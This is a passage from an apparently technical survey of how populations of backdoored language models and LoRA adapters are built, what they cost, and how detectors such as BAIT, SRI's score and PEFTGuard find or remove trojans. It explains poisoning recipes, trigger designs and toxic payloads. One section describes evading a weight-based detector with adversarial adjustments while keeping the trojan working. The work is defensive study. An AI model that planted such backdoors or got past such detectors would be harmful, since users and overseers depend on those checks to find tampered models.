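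| Route, for a trillion parameters (40 billion active) | GPU-hours per model | Cost per model | Cost of 200 models | Storage for 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | 333,000 | $913,000 | $183 million | 400 TB |
| Full fine-tune on 50 million tokens | 8.3 | $23 | $4,600 | 400 TB |
| Rank-16 adapter on 50 million tokens | 5.6 | $15 | $3,000 | 13 GB |

(The adapter's size assumes 60 layers with query and value matrices of 8,192 by 8,192.)

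Full fine-tuning is still affordable going by the table, but the inactive parameters also take up memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, a full fine-tune needs 12 TB, or 150 H100s. Those chips would finish the 8.3 GPU-hours of training in a little over three minutes. If loading the weights and starting the job takes 15 minutes, that alone uses 37.5 GPU-hours, over four times as much as the training. Each of the 200 models then costs about $126, and the whole set about $25,000. Storing the resulting 400 TB costs another $8,000 a month, assuming a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte.

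Adapters avoid most of this overhead. The frozen weights take 2 TB, which fits on four servers with eight H100s each, or on one server if the weights are in four-bit form. The builder loads the base once and trains one adapter after another on it. For models of this size, reusing a loaded base and storing small files matter far more than the one-third reduction in arithmetic.

### Populations that researchers have pretrained

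Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 language models from scratch for their poisoning experiments. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each of the resulting 24 configurations.

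Souly and colleagues report no GPU-hours, but the formula gives an estimate of them. At 20 training tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the model's size.

| Parameters | Models | GPU-hours per model at 20 tokens per parameter | GPU-hours for all models of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 27 | 30 | 950 |
| 2 billion | 27 | 330 | 10,500 |
| 7 billion | 9 | 4,100 | 36,750 |
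| 13 billion | 9 | 14,100 | 126,750 |

The total is about 175,000 GPU-hours, or $480,000 at the October price. The nine largest models account for 72% of it and the 54 smallest for less than 7%.

The set has serious gaps as a reference population. Every model received poisoned documents, so there are no clean controls. Training one clean model for each combination of size, data and seed would take 24 more runs and cost about $160,000. All the trojans are also of one kind, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. Finally, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a working trojan, so the 24 models that received that number are neither clean nor trojaned, because their training data was poisoned but they don't have the hidden behaviour.

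Cost helps explain why there is only one kind of trojan. Researchers can test for gibberish at any point during pretraining. A trojan that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to test, because a model fresh from pretraining complies with them anyway. Souly and colleagues explain that to measure such a trojan, they would have had to finish every run and then add instruction and safety training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested smaller doses of poison only with its most potent attack because pretraining was so expensive. Its researchers also trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, which left the larger ones undertrained, and they suspect that this made their results on model size less clear.

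Souly and colleagues used a cheaper method for their second trojan, which makes a model switch from English to German. They started from a checkpoint saved midway through the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued pretraining with poisoned text mixed in. One experiment took 300 steps of about two million tokens each, using 18 GPU-hours, or $50. A full run on Pythia's 300 billion tokens would take about 8,600 GPU-hours, or $24,000. The resulting models closely resemble ones poisoned during pretraining, but they all descend from the same checkpoint, so they form a shared-base population. In an ordinary pretraining run, clean text would follow the poison. Imitating this with 1,700 clean steps, like those Souly and colleagues added, takes about 100 more GPU-hours. Those steps also slowly weakened the trojan.

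The closest thing to a from-scratch population of clean models is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It repeats the pretraining of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds each, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. With the original runs, this gives 50 models, ten of each size. By the formula, the 45 new runs come to about 7,700 GPU-hours, or $21,000, which is less than the cost of two of Souly and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter models. The true figure is probably higher because very small models use a GPU inefficiently. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the compute needed.

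No one deliberately put a trojan in the 50 PolyPythias models, so a builder could use them to measure false alarms or as the clean half of a population. Using Souly and colleagues' models as the trojaned half would be a mistake, because the two halves would come from different laboratories' training recipes and a detector could score perfectly by picking up that difference alone. The builder would have to train trojaned versions with the same data and settings as the clean models, at a similar cost.

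Pretraining many copies of larger models is rare. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a team that trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B from different seeds on 210 billion tokens, which comes to about 61,000 GPU-hours, or $168,000. That team has not released its checkpoints.

### The costs outside the formula

The builder must test each model before labelling it and adding it to the population. Souly and colleagues measured their fine-tuned models' attack success rate, how often the models behaved normally without the trigger, and how often they did so when the prompt contained a similar but wrong trigger. GPT-4o judged whether each answer complied with a harmful request or refused it. If we assume 1,000 answers for each measurement and a tenth of a cent per judgement, the judging costs $3 per model, slightly more than training an adapter. The builder avoids this expense when a simple program can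 recognise the trojan's behaviour, such as a switch to German.

The builder also has to check that the model still works for ordinary purposes. Souly and colleagues did this for one poisoned fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on only 1,000 examples. On an easy set of science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned one 75%, and a fine-tune of the same size without poison 50%. Part of the drop arose because the fine-tuned models often explained an answer instead of giving its letter. Still, the unpoisoned fine-tune was damaged more than the poisoned one, and a detector trained on such pairs could learn to recognise that damage. Each test had only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. A test of that length can reveal a collapse, but detecting smaller differences between the clean and trojaned halves would need a longer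 one.

Models that fail these checks add to the cost. If a third of the runs fail, as happened with the three doses of poison that Souly and colleagues tried, each usable model costs 50% more. That adds little more than a dollar to an adapter and $80,000 to a model pretrained on two trillion tokens. Runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the trojan. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training error and poor final scores. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final performance from statistics of the weights, which might have let them stop bad runs early. Their predictions became reliable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, when 84% of the money had already been spent.

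A detector that uses trigger inversion can need about as much compute as making the models. A search of 10,000 steps, with 32 prompts of 100 tokens at each step, processes 32 million tokens. Because the search changes the prompt and not the weights, it needs about four operations per parameter per token, as adapter training does. For a model with seven billion parameters, that takes 0.6 GPU-hours, close to two-thirds of the time it took to train the adapter. Searching separately for each of many possible trojan behaviours would multiply this time.

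Staff time is the largest cost of the cheap ways to produce a model. A new build recipe needs a dataset, a trigger, a behaviour and a way to measure that behaviour, and it usually takes a few failed attempts to get right. If this takes one person an eight-hour day at $100 an hour, each recipe costs $800, which is more than the cost of training 200 adapters.

### Spending on recipes or on models

Because extra models from one recipe add little independent evidence, a builder has to decide how to divide the budget between new recipes and extra models. If a recipe costs R to design, a model costs M to make and test, and r is again the correlation between results within a recipe, the most economical number of models per recipe is

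√( (R / M) × (1 − r) / r )

If an adapter recipe costs R = $800 to design and each adapter costs M = $6 to train and judge, the formula gives about 12 models per recipe at r = 0.5 and about 35 at r = 0.1. A population of 200 adapters at 12 per recipe needs 17 recipes, which cost about $13,600 to design. The adapters themselves cost $1,200, so even doubling GPU prices would hardly change the total.

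For models of seven billion parameters pretrained on two trillion tokens, M is $160,000 and the formula gives less than one model per recipe. Every model should then have its own recipe, because designing another costs almost nothing by comparison. Money limits this route, and would even at a tenth of the price. Adapter populations are limited mainly by the builder's time to design and check different recipes. The same is true of full fine-tunes at seven billion parameters, but at a trillion the memory and storage they need make them expensive.

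## What the TrojAI programme built for language models

TrojAI produced 19,264 labelled models, almost 50% more than Sun and colleagues' adapter benchmark, but only 194 of them are large language models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and began it in 2020. In 2022 it extended TrojAI to more kinds of model, and to removing trojans as well as detecting them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, made most of the models and ran contests on them, called rounds.

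### How a round worked

For each round, the organisers trained a set of clean and trojaned models. They published some with labels so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest hidden on NIST's servers for testing. Most rounds also had a holdout, but the language-model rounds didn't, so their scores lack that check on overfitting.

Teams submitted software instead of predictions. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with the program and every library it needs. NIST ran the container on a machine without network access and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme wanted automatic tools, and that teams could have inspected the unlabelled test models by hand if they had received them. An official entry also had to be able to retrain itself on a new population of similar models, which would keep it usable after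 the contest.

NIST first ranked entries by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Many early detectors separated clean from trojaned models well but gave badly calibrated probabilities. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities, for example by keeping them away from 0 and 1. The programme eventually switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector orders the models.

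### Released and discarded models

Most TrojAI models are small networks for tasks such as reading traffic signs, sorting reviews or steering a simulated vehicle. The 194 large language models are about 1% of the total but use 25% of the storage.

| Round | Task | Training models | Hidden test models | Storage | Storage per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm-pretrain-apr2024 | Detection | 12 | 12 | 305 GB | 12.7 GB |
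| llm-instruct-oct2024 | Detection | 11 | 136 | 318 GB | 2.2 GB |
| mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024 | Removal | 2 | 21 | 193 GB | 8.4 GB |

TrojAI also kept 28,235 models that it left out of every round, about three for every two that it used. According to Reese and colleagues, these models were either not accurate enough for release or spares from training trojaned models in bulk. The proportion varies widely between rounds. A sentiment-classification round in March 2021 used 2,664 models and left 15,464 unused, while a question-answering round in August 2023 used 360 and left 390 unused.

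The counts combine failures with spares, so they don't give a failure rate, but they suggest that a builder should plan for many more runs than finished models. If all 28,235 leftover models had failed, each usable model would have taken about two and a half runs. For a full fine-tune of seven billion parameters, that would raise the computing cost from $4 to about $10. None of the leftovers come from the language-model rounds, so they don't show how often a trojan fails to take hold in a large language model.

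### The round of April 2024

TrojAI could start work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its Llama models to researchers in February 2023. NIST's web page for the first round on such models, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, describes seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models trained further on English text to predict the next token. Half are full fine-tunes and half are LoRA adapters, and half of all the models are trojaned. NIST withheld the dataset used for the extra training.

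Reese and colleagues count 12 training models in this round, but NIST lists only two, a full fine-tune and an adapter, both trojaned. The two counts probably describe different versions of the set, since NIST calls the pair "Revision 1" and Reese and colleagues mention a second revision. The reported size of 305 GB also fits the larger count better. At about 14 GB per model, 24 models would take 336 GB and 14 would take 196 GB. Anyone planning to train on this set should check how many models the download contains.

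The base model is also uncertain. NIST cites the pretrained Llama-2-7B, but one competing team, in its section of the final report, names the chat version, which Meta trained further for conversation. The two have different weights, so subtracting the wrong one from the full fine-tunes would add the difference between them to every computed update. The adapters avoid this problem because NIST includes a copy of the base model in the same folder.

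Those copies also cancel the storage advantage of adapters, since each adapter model takes up 12.7 GB, about as much as a full fine-tune. Storing the shared base once would have cut the number of full-size files from 24 to 13 and the total storage from 305 GB to about 165 GB.

The rest of the folder is a useful template for a builder. It includes the label, the training settings, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Some folders also have measurements of how well the trojan works and example texts with and without the trigger.

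NIST allowed each detector 30 minutes per model, which limits the methods that can compete. The 10,000-step trigger search from the previous section would take about 36 minutes on an H100, and longer on NIST's test machines, which had older, slower chips. In an earlier object-detection round with a ten-minute limit, several existing trigger-inversion methods took an average of 50 hours per model.

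### Triggers that the model completed itself

All of TrojAI's text triggers were words or short phrases inserted into the input. The organisers chose the early ones by hand. Some were strings of unrelated words, which rarely occur by accident but look odd to a reader. Others were common idioms, which look natural but can set off the trojan when a user types them innocently. The organisers had used colour filters to alter entire images, but they didn't try triggers that alter an entire text.

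In the April 2024 round, the response was also fixed, so the model was supposed to produce a particular piece of text when the trigger phrase appeared. This made the trojans very easy to find, because a trojaned model would complete the trigger or the response when given only part of it. Reese and colleagues give the example of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", a trojaned model would add "laboratory thermometer", because it had seen the whole phrase many times while learning the trojan and rarely anywhere else.

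A likely reason is that next-token training teaches a model to predict every token in a text, including the tokens of the trigger. Training that was meant to teach "when you see this phrase, do that" therefore also taught the phrase itself. Some instruction-tuning setups avoid this by calculating the training error only on the model's answer and not on the user's prompt, but the model would still have memorised a fixed response.

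The flaw makes the search much smaller. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases, but if the model completes a phrase from its first token, a detector needs to try only 32,000 starting points.

### Two perfect detectors

Two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 on this round, and both looked for memorised text. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built BAIT, which searches for the trojan's response without needing the trigger.

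1. Take a set of ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger.
2. Add the same candidate token to the end of each prompt.
3. Calculate the model's probabilities for the next token and average them over all the prompts.
4. If one token has a high average probability, add it to every prompt and repeat.
5. Score the resulting sequence by how strongly the model favoured each step, and flag the model if the score is above 0.9.
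6. Do this for every token in the vocabulary as the starting point.

In a clean model, the next token usually depends on the prompt, so the probability averaged over prompts is spread across many tokens. A model trained to give one fixed response tends to continue that response after any prompt once it has the first token. The Purdue team proved, under certain assumptions about the training, that the average probability of each following token stays above a lower bound. In practice, the average over a small number of prompts is noisy, and the correct token may not rank first. BAIT therefore follows several of the most likely tokens at each step and drops sequences when the model is too uncertain about them.

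The team also tested BAIT on its own models. It fine-tuned 110 models from four open base models, trojaned half of them, and varied the random seed, the length of training and the share of poisoned data. Each trojan needed two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and one in the user's message. The team added 12 TrojAI models and three commercial models that it trojaned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for a total of 125. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, and five trigger-search methods adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. The test covers a fair range of base models and triggers, but every trojan in it has a fixed response, which is what BAIT looks for.

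The research institute SRI International used a memorisation score. It splits a sequence into a beginning x and an ending y and calculates

P(x, y) × log( P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) )

where P(x, y) is the probability that the model produces the whole sequence, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of the two parts. The fraction measures how much more likely the ending becomes once the beginning is there. To take invented numbers, suppose "laboratory thermometer" has a probability of 0.9 after "mercury" and of one in a billion in general. The fraction is then 900 million, and its natural logarithm is about 21. For "York" after "New", with probabilities of 0.3 and one in 10,000, the fraction is 3,000 and the logarithm 8. The factor P(x, y) gives more weight to sequences that the model readily produces, so ordinary set phrases can score highly too. SRI's detector generates candidate sequences,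 tries different splits and flags a model if a sequence has a suspiciously high score.

Both detectors ranked the models perfectly, but the probabilities they gave were cautious. Cross-entropy was 0.32 for BAIT and 0.28 for SRI's method, and a detector that gave the right answer a probability of about 75% every time would score 0.28.

The hidden set had only 12 models. A detector that guessed would rank all six trojaned models above all six clean ones once in 924 attempts on average, so a perfect score is unlikely to be luck. But six clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. By the calculation used earlier for perfect scores, no false alarms among six models is compatible with a true rate of up to 46%. BAIT's result on the second revision of the round is better evidence, because the team had developed the detector on the first revision and got a perfect score on the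 second at the first attempt, without tuning, although the same organisers produced both revisions.

### The repair: trojans that change the meaning of an answer

To fix the flaw, the organisers kept a fixed phrase as the trigger but stopped using a fixed response. They used an open Llama model to write a second, altered answer to each question in a public question-and-answer dataset. The language models then learned to give the ordinary answer without the trigger and the altered one with it.

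In one of these trojans, the model answers the question correctly and then shifts into an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. The trojaned models produced advertisements that weren't in their training data and often suited the question. The trojan had therefore become a general behaviour, so a detector had no particular string of words to find.

This should make BAIT's task much harder, because many continuations are possible after the first word of an advertisement, and they depend on the question. SRI's score could also no longer rely on a memorised response. The trigger is still a fixed phrase, though, and a model could reveal it if its training had included predicting the prompt.

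The new trojans suit the instruction-tuned models of October 2024. NIST's public record of the training set, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), describes models in which a known trigger causes incorrect behaviour. The October rounds probably contain TrojAI's largest models, which have nine billion parameters, since the April models all have seven billion. The October detection set averages 2.2 GB per model, too little for full copies of nine-billion-parameter models, so most of its models are probably stored as adapters or are much smaller.

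It is unclear how well detectors handled the new trojans. The final report's table of trigger-inversion scores gives scores for the April round but not the October round. The Purdue team says BAIT won "the two LLM rounds", but it may be counting the two revisions of the April round.

The repair also makes the builder's work harder, because a short program can detect a fixed sentence, but recognising an advertisement for a product that doesn't exist takes a person or another language model. The test is closer to what a real attacker might do, though, since an attacker has no reason to make a model recite the same sentence every time.

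### Removing trojans

The third round asked teams to remove trojans instead of detecting them. NIST gave each entry 21 hidden models and scored the repaired versions by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (MMLU after / MMLU before)

The first part is the share of the trojan's success that the repair removed, and the second is the share of the model's general ability that survived. The first part counts as 1 for clean models. A leaderboard snapshot with entries up to late December 2024 shows seven results, five of which are below.

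| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Third (NIST's example software) | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Sixth | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Seventh | 58% | 23% | 0.22 |

The best entry on the leaderboard scored only slightly higher than returning every model unchanged would. The leaderboard's MMLU averages for trojaned models, clean models and all models are consistent only if 12 of the 21 models were trojaned. Returning the models unchanged would therefore score 1 on the nine clean models and 0 on the 12 trojaned ones, for an average of 0.43. The scores imply that the trojans succeeded about 80% of the time before repair and that the best entry cut this by 14 percentage points. The two lowest-ranked entries reduced it further, but their models scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing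 among four answers.

SRI also trained Tele-LoRA on known examples. This small network reads a model's internal activity on ordinary sentences and produces an adapter meant to suppress the trojan. It has only 30,000 trainable parameters, so it can learn from very few trojaned models. SRI reports that a version trained to make one Llama model resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) also worked on a smaller Llama and a Gemma model. This result is encouraging for anyone with a small reference population, but the models in that test weren't trojaned.

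### Weight analysis on large models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis gets worse as models grow. Their most direct evidence is an experiment that kept the dataset and trigger type fixed while increasing network size, and found that detection accuracy fell as the networks grew. They advise caution, partly because different architectures aren't strictly comparable. They also note that compressing a model, by removing weights or storing them less precisely, can hide the marks of a trojan or produce similar ones.

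None of this evidence comes from TrojAI's large language models. The final report's chapter on weight analysis gives scores only up to round 18, a malware contest, and the April language-model contest was round 19. Weight analysis did well on the language models of round 15, but those averaged about 0.6 GB each, roughly a twentieth of the size of the April models.

The April round couldn't have tested weight analysis fairly. A classifier needs examples of both classes, and both training models that NIST lists were trojaned. NIST told teams to find clean models on Hugging Face, but those would differ from the trojaned pair in much more than the trojan. So the success of BAIT and SRI's method doesn't show that weight analysis fails on models of this size. The perfect scores on adapters reported earlier come from narrow populations, but they show that a detector can sometimes separate trojaned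 from clean updates when it has enough training examples.

### Why there are so few training models

TrojAI's organisers wanted the small training sets to encourage more general detectors and to imitate realistic conditions, in which a defender has few examples of the kind of model under suspicion. Reese and colleagues give computing cost as the reason for fine-tuning language models instead of training them from scratch, but not as the reason for the small number of fine-tunes. At the prices in the previous section, fine-tuning all 194 models on 50 million tokens each would cost about $1,000 at most.

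Testing may have been a bigger constraint. With a limit of 30 minutes per model, one entry could take up to six hours on the 12 test models in April. Under the same limit, the 136 test models in October would take up to 68 hours on a single graphics card. Teams could normally submit about every 12 hours. In the removal round, entries took between 4.5 and 19 hours to process 21 models.

NIST has also published a separate record for the April test set, so a builder can examine the hidden half of that round too. Together, the two halves contain 24 models by the final report's count, or 14 by NIST's, well short of the 50 or so that Huster and colleagues' method needs. The models' trojans also have the flaw that made them easy to find, so the models are better used as a small outside test for a detector trained on another population than as training data.

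## Populations of adapters on one shared base

Training adapters on a shared base lets a builder make far more models than TrojAI could for its language-model rounds. PADBench, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues released with PEFTGuard, is the largest example here. It has 5,900 clean and 7,400 trojaned adapters, and 9,300 of the 13,300 use Llama-2-7B as their base model.

### Building PADBench

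The procedure is short:

1. Take a public dataset for one task, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative.
2. Draw a random subset of it.
3. For a trojaned adapter, add the trigger to 5% of the examples and change their answers to the one the attacker wants. For a clean adapter, use a subset without poison.
4. Train one adapter on the subset.
5. Repeat with new subsets, usually until there are 250 clean and 250 trojaned adapters.

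Two adapters with the same settings and label therefore differ only in their random subsets and in the randomness of training. The subsets also overlap, and if each contains half of the dataset, any two share about half of their examples on average. Sun and colleagues made the test adapters in the same way, so a detector's test adapters were trained on much the same text as its training adapters.

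The table shows how the adapters for language models divide between the five datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Trigger | Answer when triggered | Clean | Trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Judging film reviews | Four kinds | "positive" | 500 | 1,250 |
| AG News | Sorting news stories | Four kinds | "World" | 250 | 1,000 |
| SQuAD | Answering questions | A fixed sentence | "idiot" | 250 | 250 |
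| toxic-backdoors-alpaca | Following instructions | The word "SolidGoldMagikarp" | Toxic text | 250 | 250 |
| toxic-backdoors-hard | Following instructions | A sentence containing "Manchester United" | Toxic text | 4,150 | 4,150 |

The other 1,000 adapters are for an image classifier and a model that answers questions about pictures. IMDB and AG News have fewer clean adapters than trojaned ones because of the reuse described earlier.

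IMDB and AG News each have four kinds of trigger, all from earlier research. RIPPLES inserts one of five rare strings, such as "cf" or "mn", at a random place in the text. InsertSent adds a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film with friends. Syntactic rewrites the text to fit a grammatical template that opens with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd uses a language model to rewrite it in biblical style. The last two change the whole text, which none of TrojAI's text triggers do.

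Most settings use Llama-2-7B as the base. Sun and colleagues repeated the toxic-backdoors-hard setting on Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, ChatGLM-6B-v2 and Flan-T5-XL. They also repeated one IMDB setting on RoBERTa-base, a much smaller and older model. Each of these bases has 250 clean and 250 trojaned adapters.

On Llama-2-7B they also varied the kind of adapter. Besides plain LoRA and QLoRA, they used three variants:

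- LoRA+ gives the matrix B a much higher learning rate than A.
- DoRA splits each weight matrix into a size and a direction and applies the low-rank update to the direction.
- AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each update during training, according to how important its parts seem to be.

The usual rank in PADBench is 256, but eight smaller sets of 50 clean and 50 trojaned adapters use other ranks from 8 to 2,048. At rank 2,048, the two matrices whose product is a 4,096 by 4,096 update hold 16.8 million numbers, as many as the full matrix. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-2-7B takes about 270 MB, compared with 17 MB at rank 16, so PADBench takes up terabytes.

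The last set of variations changes which matrices the adapter modifies, which by default are the query and value matrices of every layer. Sun and colleagues also trained adapters on one matrix per layer at rank 512 and on four at rank 128, which keeps the number of trainable parameters constant. Their inventory lists these adapters under toxic-backdoors-hard, but their main text lists them under toxic-backdoors-alpaca. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), who later reused the benchmark in *Z-PEFT*, report that it supplies weights only for query and value matrices, so anyone who needs adapters on other matrices may want to check the files first.

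### What the 13,300 adapters have in common

PADBench's settings mostly change one thing at a time from a default. This works well for testing whether a single factor, such as rank, affects detection, but it covers few combinations. For example, no adapter on Qwen has a style trigger, and no AdaLoRA adapter has a rare-word trigger.

The benchmark is also concentrated on a few trojans. By the inventory's count, 4,150 of the 7,400 trojaned adapters (56%) share the "Manchester United" trigger and the goal of producing toxic text. Every other dataset also has a single target answer. Training a detector on the whole benchmark would expose it to many kinds of adapter but only about seven text triggers, counting the five rare strings as one.

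Sun and colleagues use a poisoning rate of 5% throughout but do not give the size of the subsets, so the number of poisoned examples behind each trojan is unknown. Souly and colleagues found that this number affects whether a trojan takes hold far more than the poisoning rate does.

Most of the trojans work well. On film reviews and news stories, the trojaned adapters' average attack success rate is between 93% and nearly 100%, depending on the setting, and on ordinary text they are within one percentage point of the clean adapters' accuracy. On toxic-backdoors-hard, the results vary much more:

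| Adapters | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 84% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, LoRA | 68% |
| Flan-T5-XL, LoRA | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B, AdaLoRA | 11% |

Sun and colleagues kept the weak adapters because they considered a model that produces toxic text only occasionally still a risk. PADBench therefore labels an adapter "trojaned" according to how it was trained, whether or not the trojan works. PEFTGuard separated the AdaLoRA adapters from clean ones without error, although their trojans fired only about one time in nine. It must therefore be detecting some trace of the poisoned training rather than a working trojan. That may suit someone who screens downloads, but a builder who wants to study working trojans should drop the failures or label them separately.

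### How PEFTGuard reads an adapter

PEFTGuard turns each adapter into something like an image and trains a small image-style network on it.

1. Multiply B by A to get the full-size update for each matrix.
2. Stack the updates like the colour channels of a picture, with two sheets for each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers.
3. Pass the stack through a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the sheets and produces a much smaller summary.
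4. Pass the summary through ordinary dense layers, which give the verdict of clean or trojaned.

Sun and colleagues justify the first step by noting that it gives adapters of different ranks the same shape. It also helps because many different pairs of A and B produce the same adapter. For example, swapping two columns of B and the matching two rows of A changes both matrices but not the product BA, so the adapter behaves identically. Only the product is therefore comparable across adapters.

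The convolution saves memory, since a dense layer with 512 outputs attached directly to the billion numbers in the stack would need about 550 billion weights. The type of compression also affects accuracy. On one news-sorting set, accuracy fell from 98% to 89% when Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with the largest value in each region, and to chance when they used the average. The marks of a trojan seem to be in a few strong local values that an average hides.

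PEFTGuard rarely misclassifies test adapters made with the same recipe as its training adapters. Each result below is an average over three training runs, with a separate classifier for each setting.

| What varies between settings | Number of settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and trigger, on Llama-2-7B | 11 | 98.3% to 100% |
| Kind of adapter | 5 | 98.0% to 100% |
| Base model | 7 | 98.3% to 100% |
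| Matrices that the adapter modifies | 6 | 100% |

The lowest AUC for any combination of dataset and trigger was 0.984, for grammatical triggers in film reviews. These scores come from an easy test, since a test adapter differs from training adapters with the same label in little more than its random subset. PEFTGuard did much worse on some kinds of trojan and adapter that were missing from its training set.

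Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with four older detectors on RoBERTa adapters that classify film reviews. PEFTGuard reached about 99% accuracy, Meta Neural Trojan Detection 88%, a trigger-inversion method 76%, and the other two 50%. Of the older detectors, only Meta Neural Trojan Detection could be applied to the instruction-following adapters for Llama-2-7B, because the other three rely on a classifier's output scores. It reached 51% accuracy, with an AUC of 0.51, while PEFTGuard reached 100%.

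Meta Neural Trojan Detection probably failed because the trojan barely affects Llama-2-7B's response unless "Manchester United" appears in the input, and there are far too many possible texts for the detector's few tuned queries to come close to that phrase. PEFTGuard reads the weights, so it doesn't have to activate the trojan.

### What attackers can do with a public population

An attacker can download PADBench as easily as a defender can. To simulate such an attacker, Sun and colleagues trained a second detector on the same data and with the same settings as PEFTGuard. They adjusted trojaned adapters until this copy classified them as clean, then tested the adjusted adapters on PEFTGuard itself.

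| Method of adjustment | Adapters that PEFTGuard missed | Accuracy on ordinary text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Random noise, moderate | 0% | 95% | 99% |
| PGD, small steps | 21% | 97% | 98% |
| C&W, gentlest setting | 34% | 97% | 94% |
| PGD, larger steps | 65% | 97% | 79% |
| I-FGSM, largest steps | 100% | 97% | 46% |

(PGD, C&W and I-FGSM are standard ways to search for small changes that fool a classifier.)

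Sun and colleagues found that with the gentlest C&W setting, a third of the trojaned adapters got past the detector, and on average the adjusted adapters kept their ordinary accuracy and a 94% attack success rate. They conclude that evasion badly weakens the attack, because the strongest adjustments ruin the trojan or the model, but these figures suggest that an attacker can avoid much of that damage. An attacker who only has to publish one adapter could make a few dozen, test them on a copy of the detector and keep the best. A defender can make this harder by keeping some of the training adapters private, so that the attacker's copy is less accurate.

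### Describing an adapter by its spectrum

A second approach reduces each update to a few statistics. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, each weighted by a number called a singular value. A rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values, which together are called its spectrum.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* starts from the idea that a trojan is a simple rule, such as "if you see cf, write HACKED", which one strong component of the weight update can encode. A trojaned adapter should therefore have one large singular value and several small ones, while a clean adapter's values should be more even. Two made-up updates of rank four illustrate what the statistics measure.

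| Statistic | Clean update | Trojaned update |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Largest singular value | 4 | 8 |
| Overall size (square root of the sum of squares) | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Concentration (largest divided by the sum) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Entropy (how evenly the values are spread) | 1.28 | 0.71 |

The fifth statistic, kurtosis, measures whether a few extreme numbers dominate the update's entries.

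The first version of the study, from February 2026, used 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters on Llama-3.2-3B, all of rank 16. The clean adapters were trained on eight public datasets for tasks such as arithmetic, coding and answering questions. Half of the trojaned adapters had rare-token triggers and half had contextual triggers (particular phrases or patterns). Their poisoning rates cycled through 1%, 3% and 5%.

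For each adapter, the detector adds up the updates to the four attention matrices in layer 21, calculates the five statistics, and measures how far each is from the average for clean adapters. A logistic regression combines the five distances, with kurtosis and concentration receiving about 80% of the weight. On 50 new clean adapters and 50 new trojaned ones, the detector classified 97% correctly, with one false alarm and two missed trojans. One false alarm in 50 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11%.

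The revised version keeps the four matrices separate, which gives 20 numbers per adapter, and adds a Qwen and a Gemma model as bases. Each base has its own detector, fitted on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters and tested on another 50 of each. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly. But the test adapters used the same triggers as the fitting adapters, so these results, like PEFTGuard's, are for detecting trojans made with a known recipe.

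The revised study also varied the layer and the rank, and scored each choice by how well it separated clean from trojaned adapters, on a scale from 0 to 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. At layer 21, the score was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32, so the layer made much more difference than the rank. The study's phrase "the finetuned layer" suggests that its adapters changed only one layer. Adapters usually change many, as PADBench's do, so the results may not fully apply to them.

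Another of its measurements is relevant to choosing a poisoning rate. For a Llama adapter whose trojan makes the model output "HACKED", the researchers translated the strongest component of an update into the words it promotes and looked for "HACKED" among the top 20. The word's average position was 4.75 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%, where 21 means the word was absent from the top 20. The signal weakened as the poisoning rate fell, so a population like PADBench, which uses 5% throughout, may make detection look easier than it would be against a careful attacker who uses a lower rate.

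### The same statistics on PADBench

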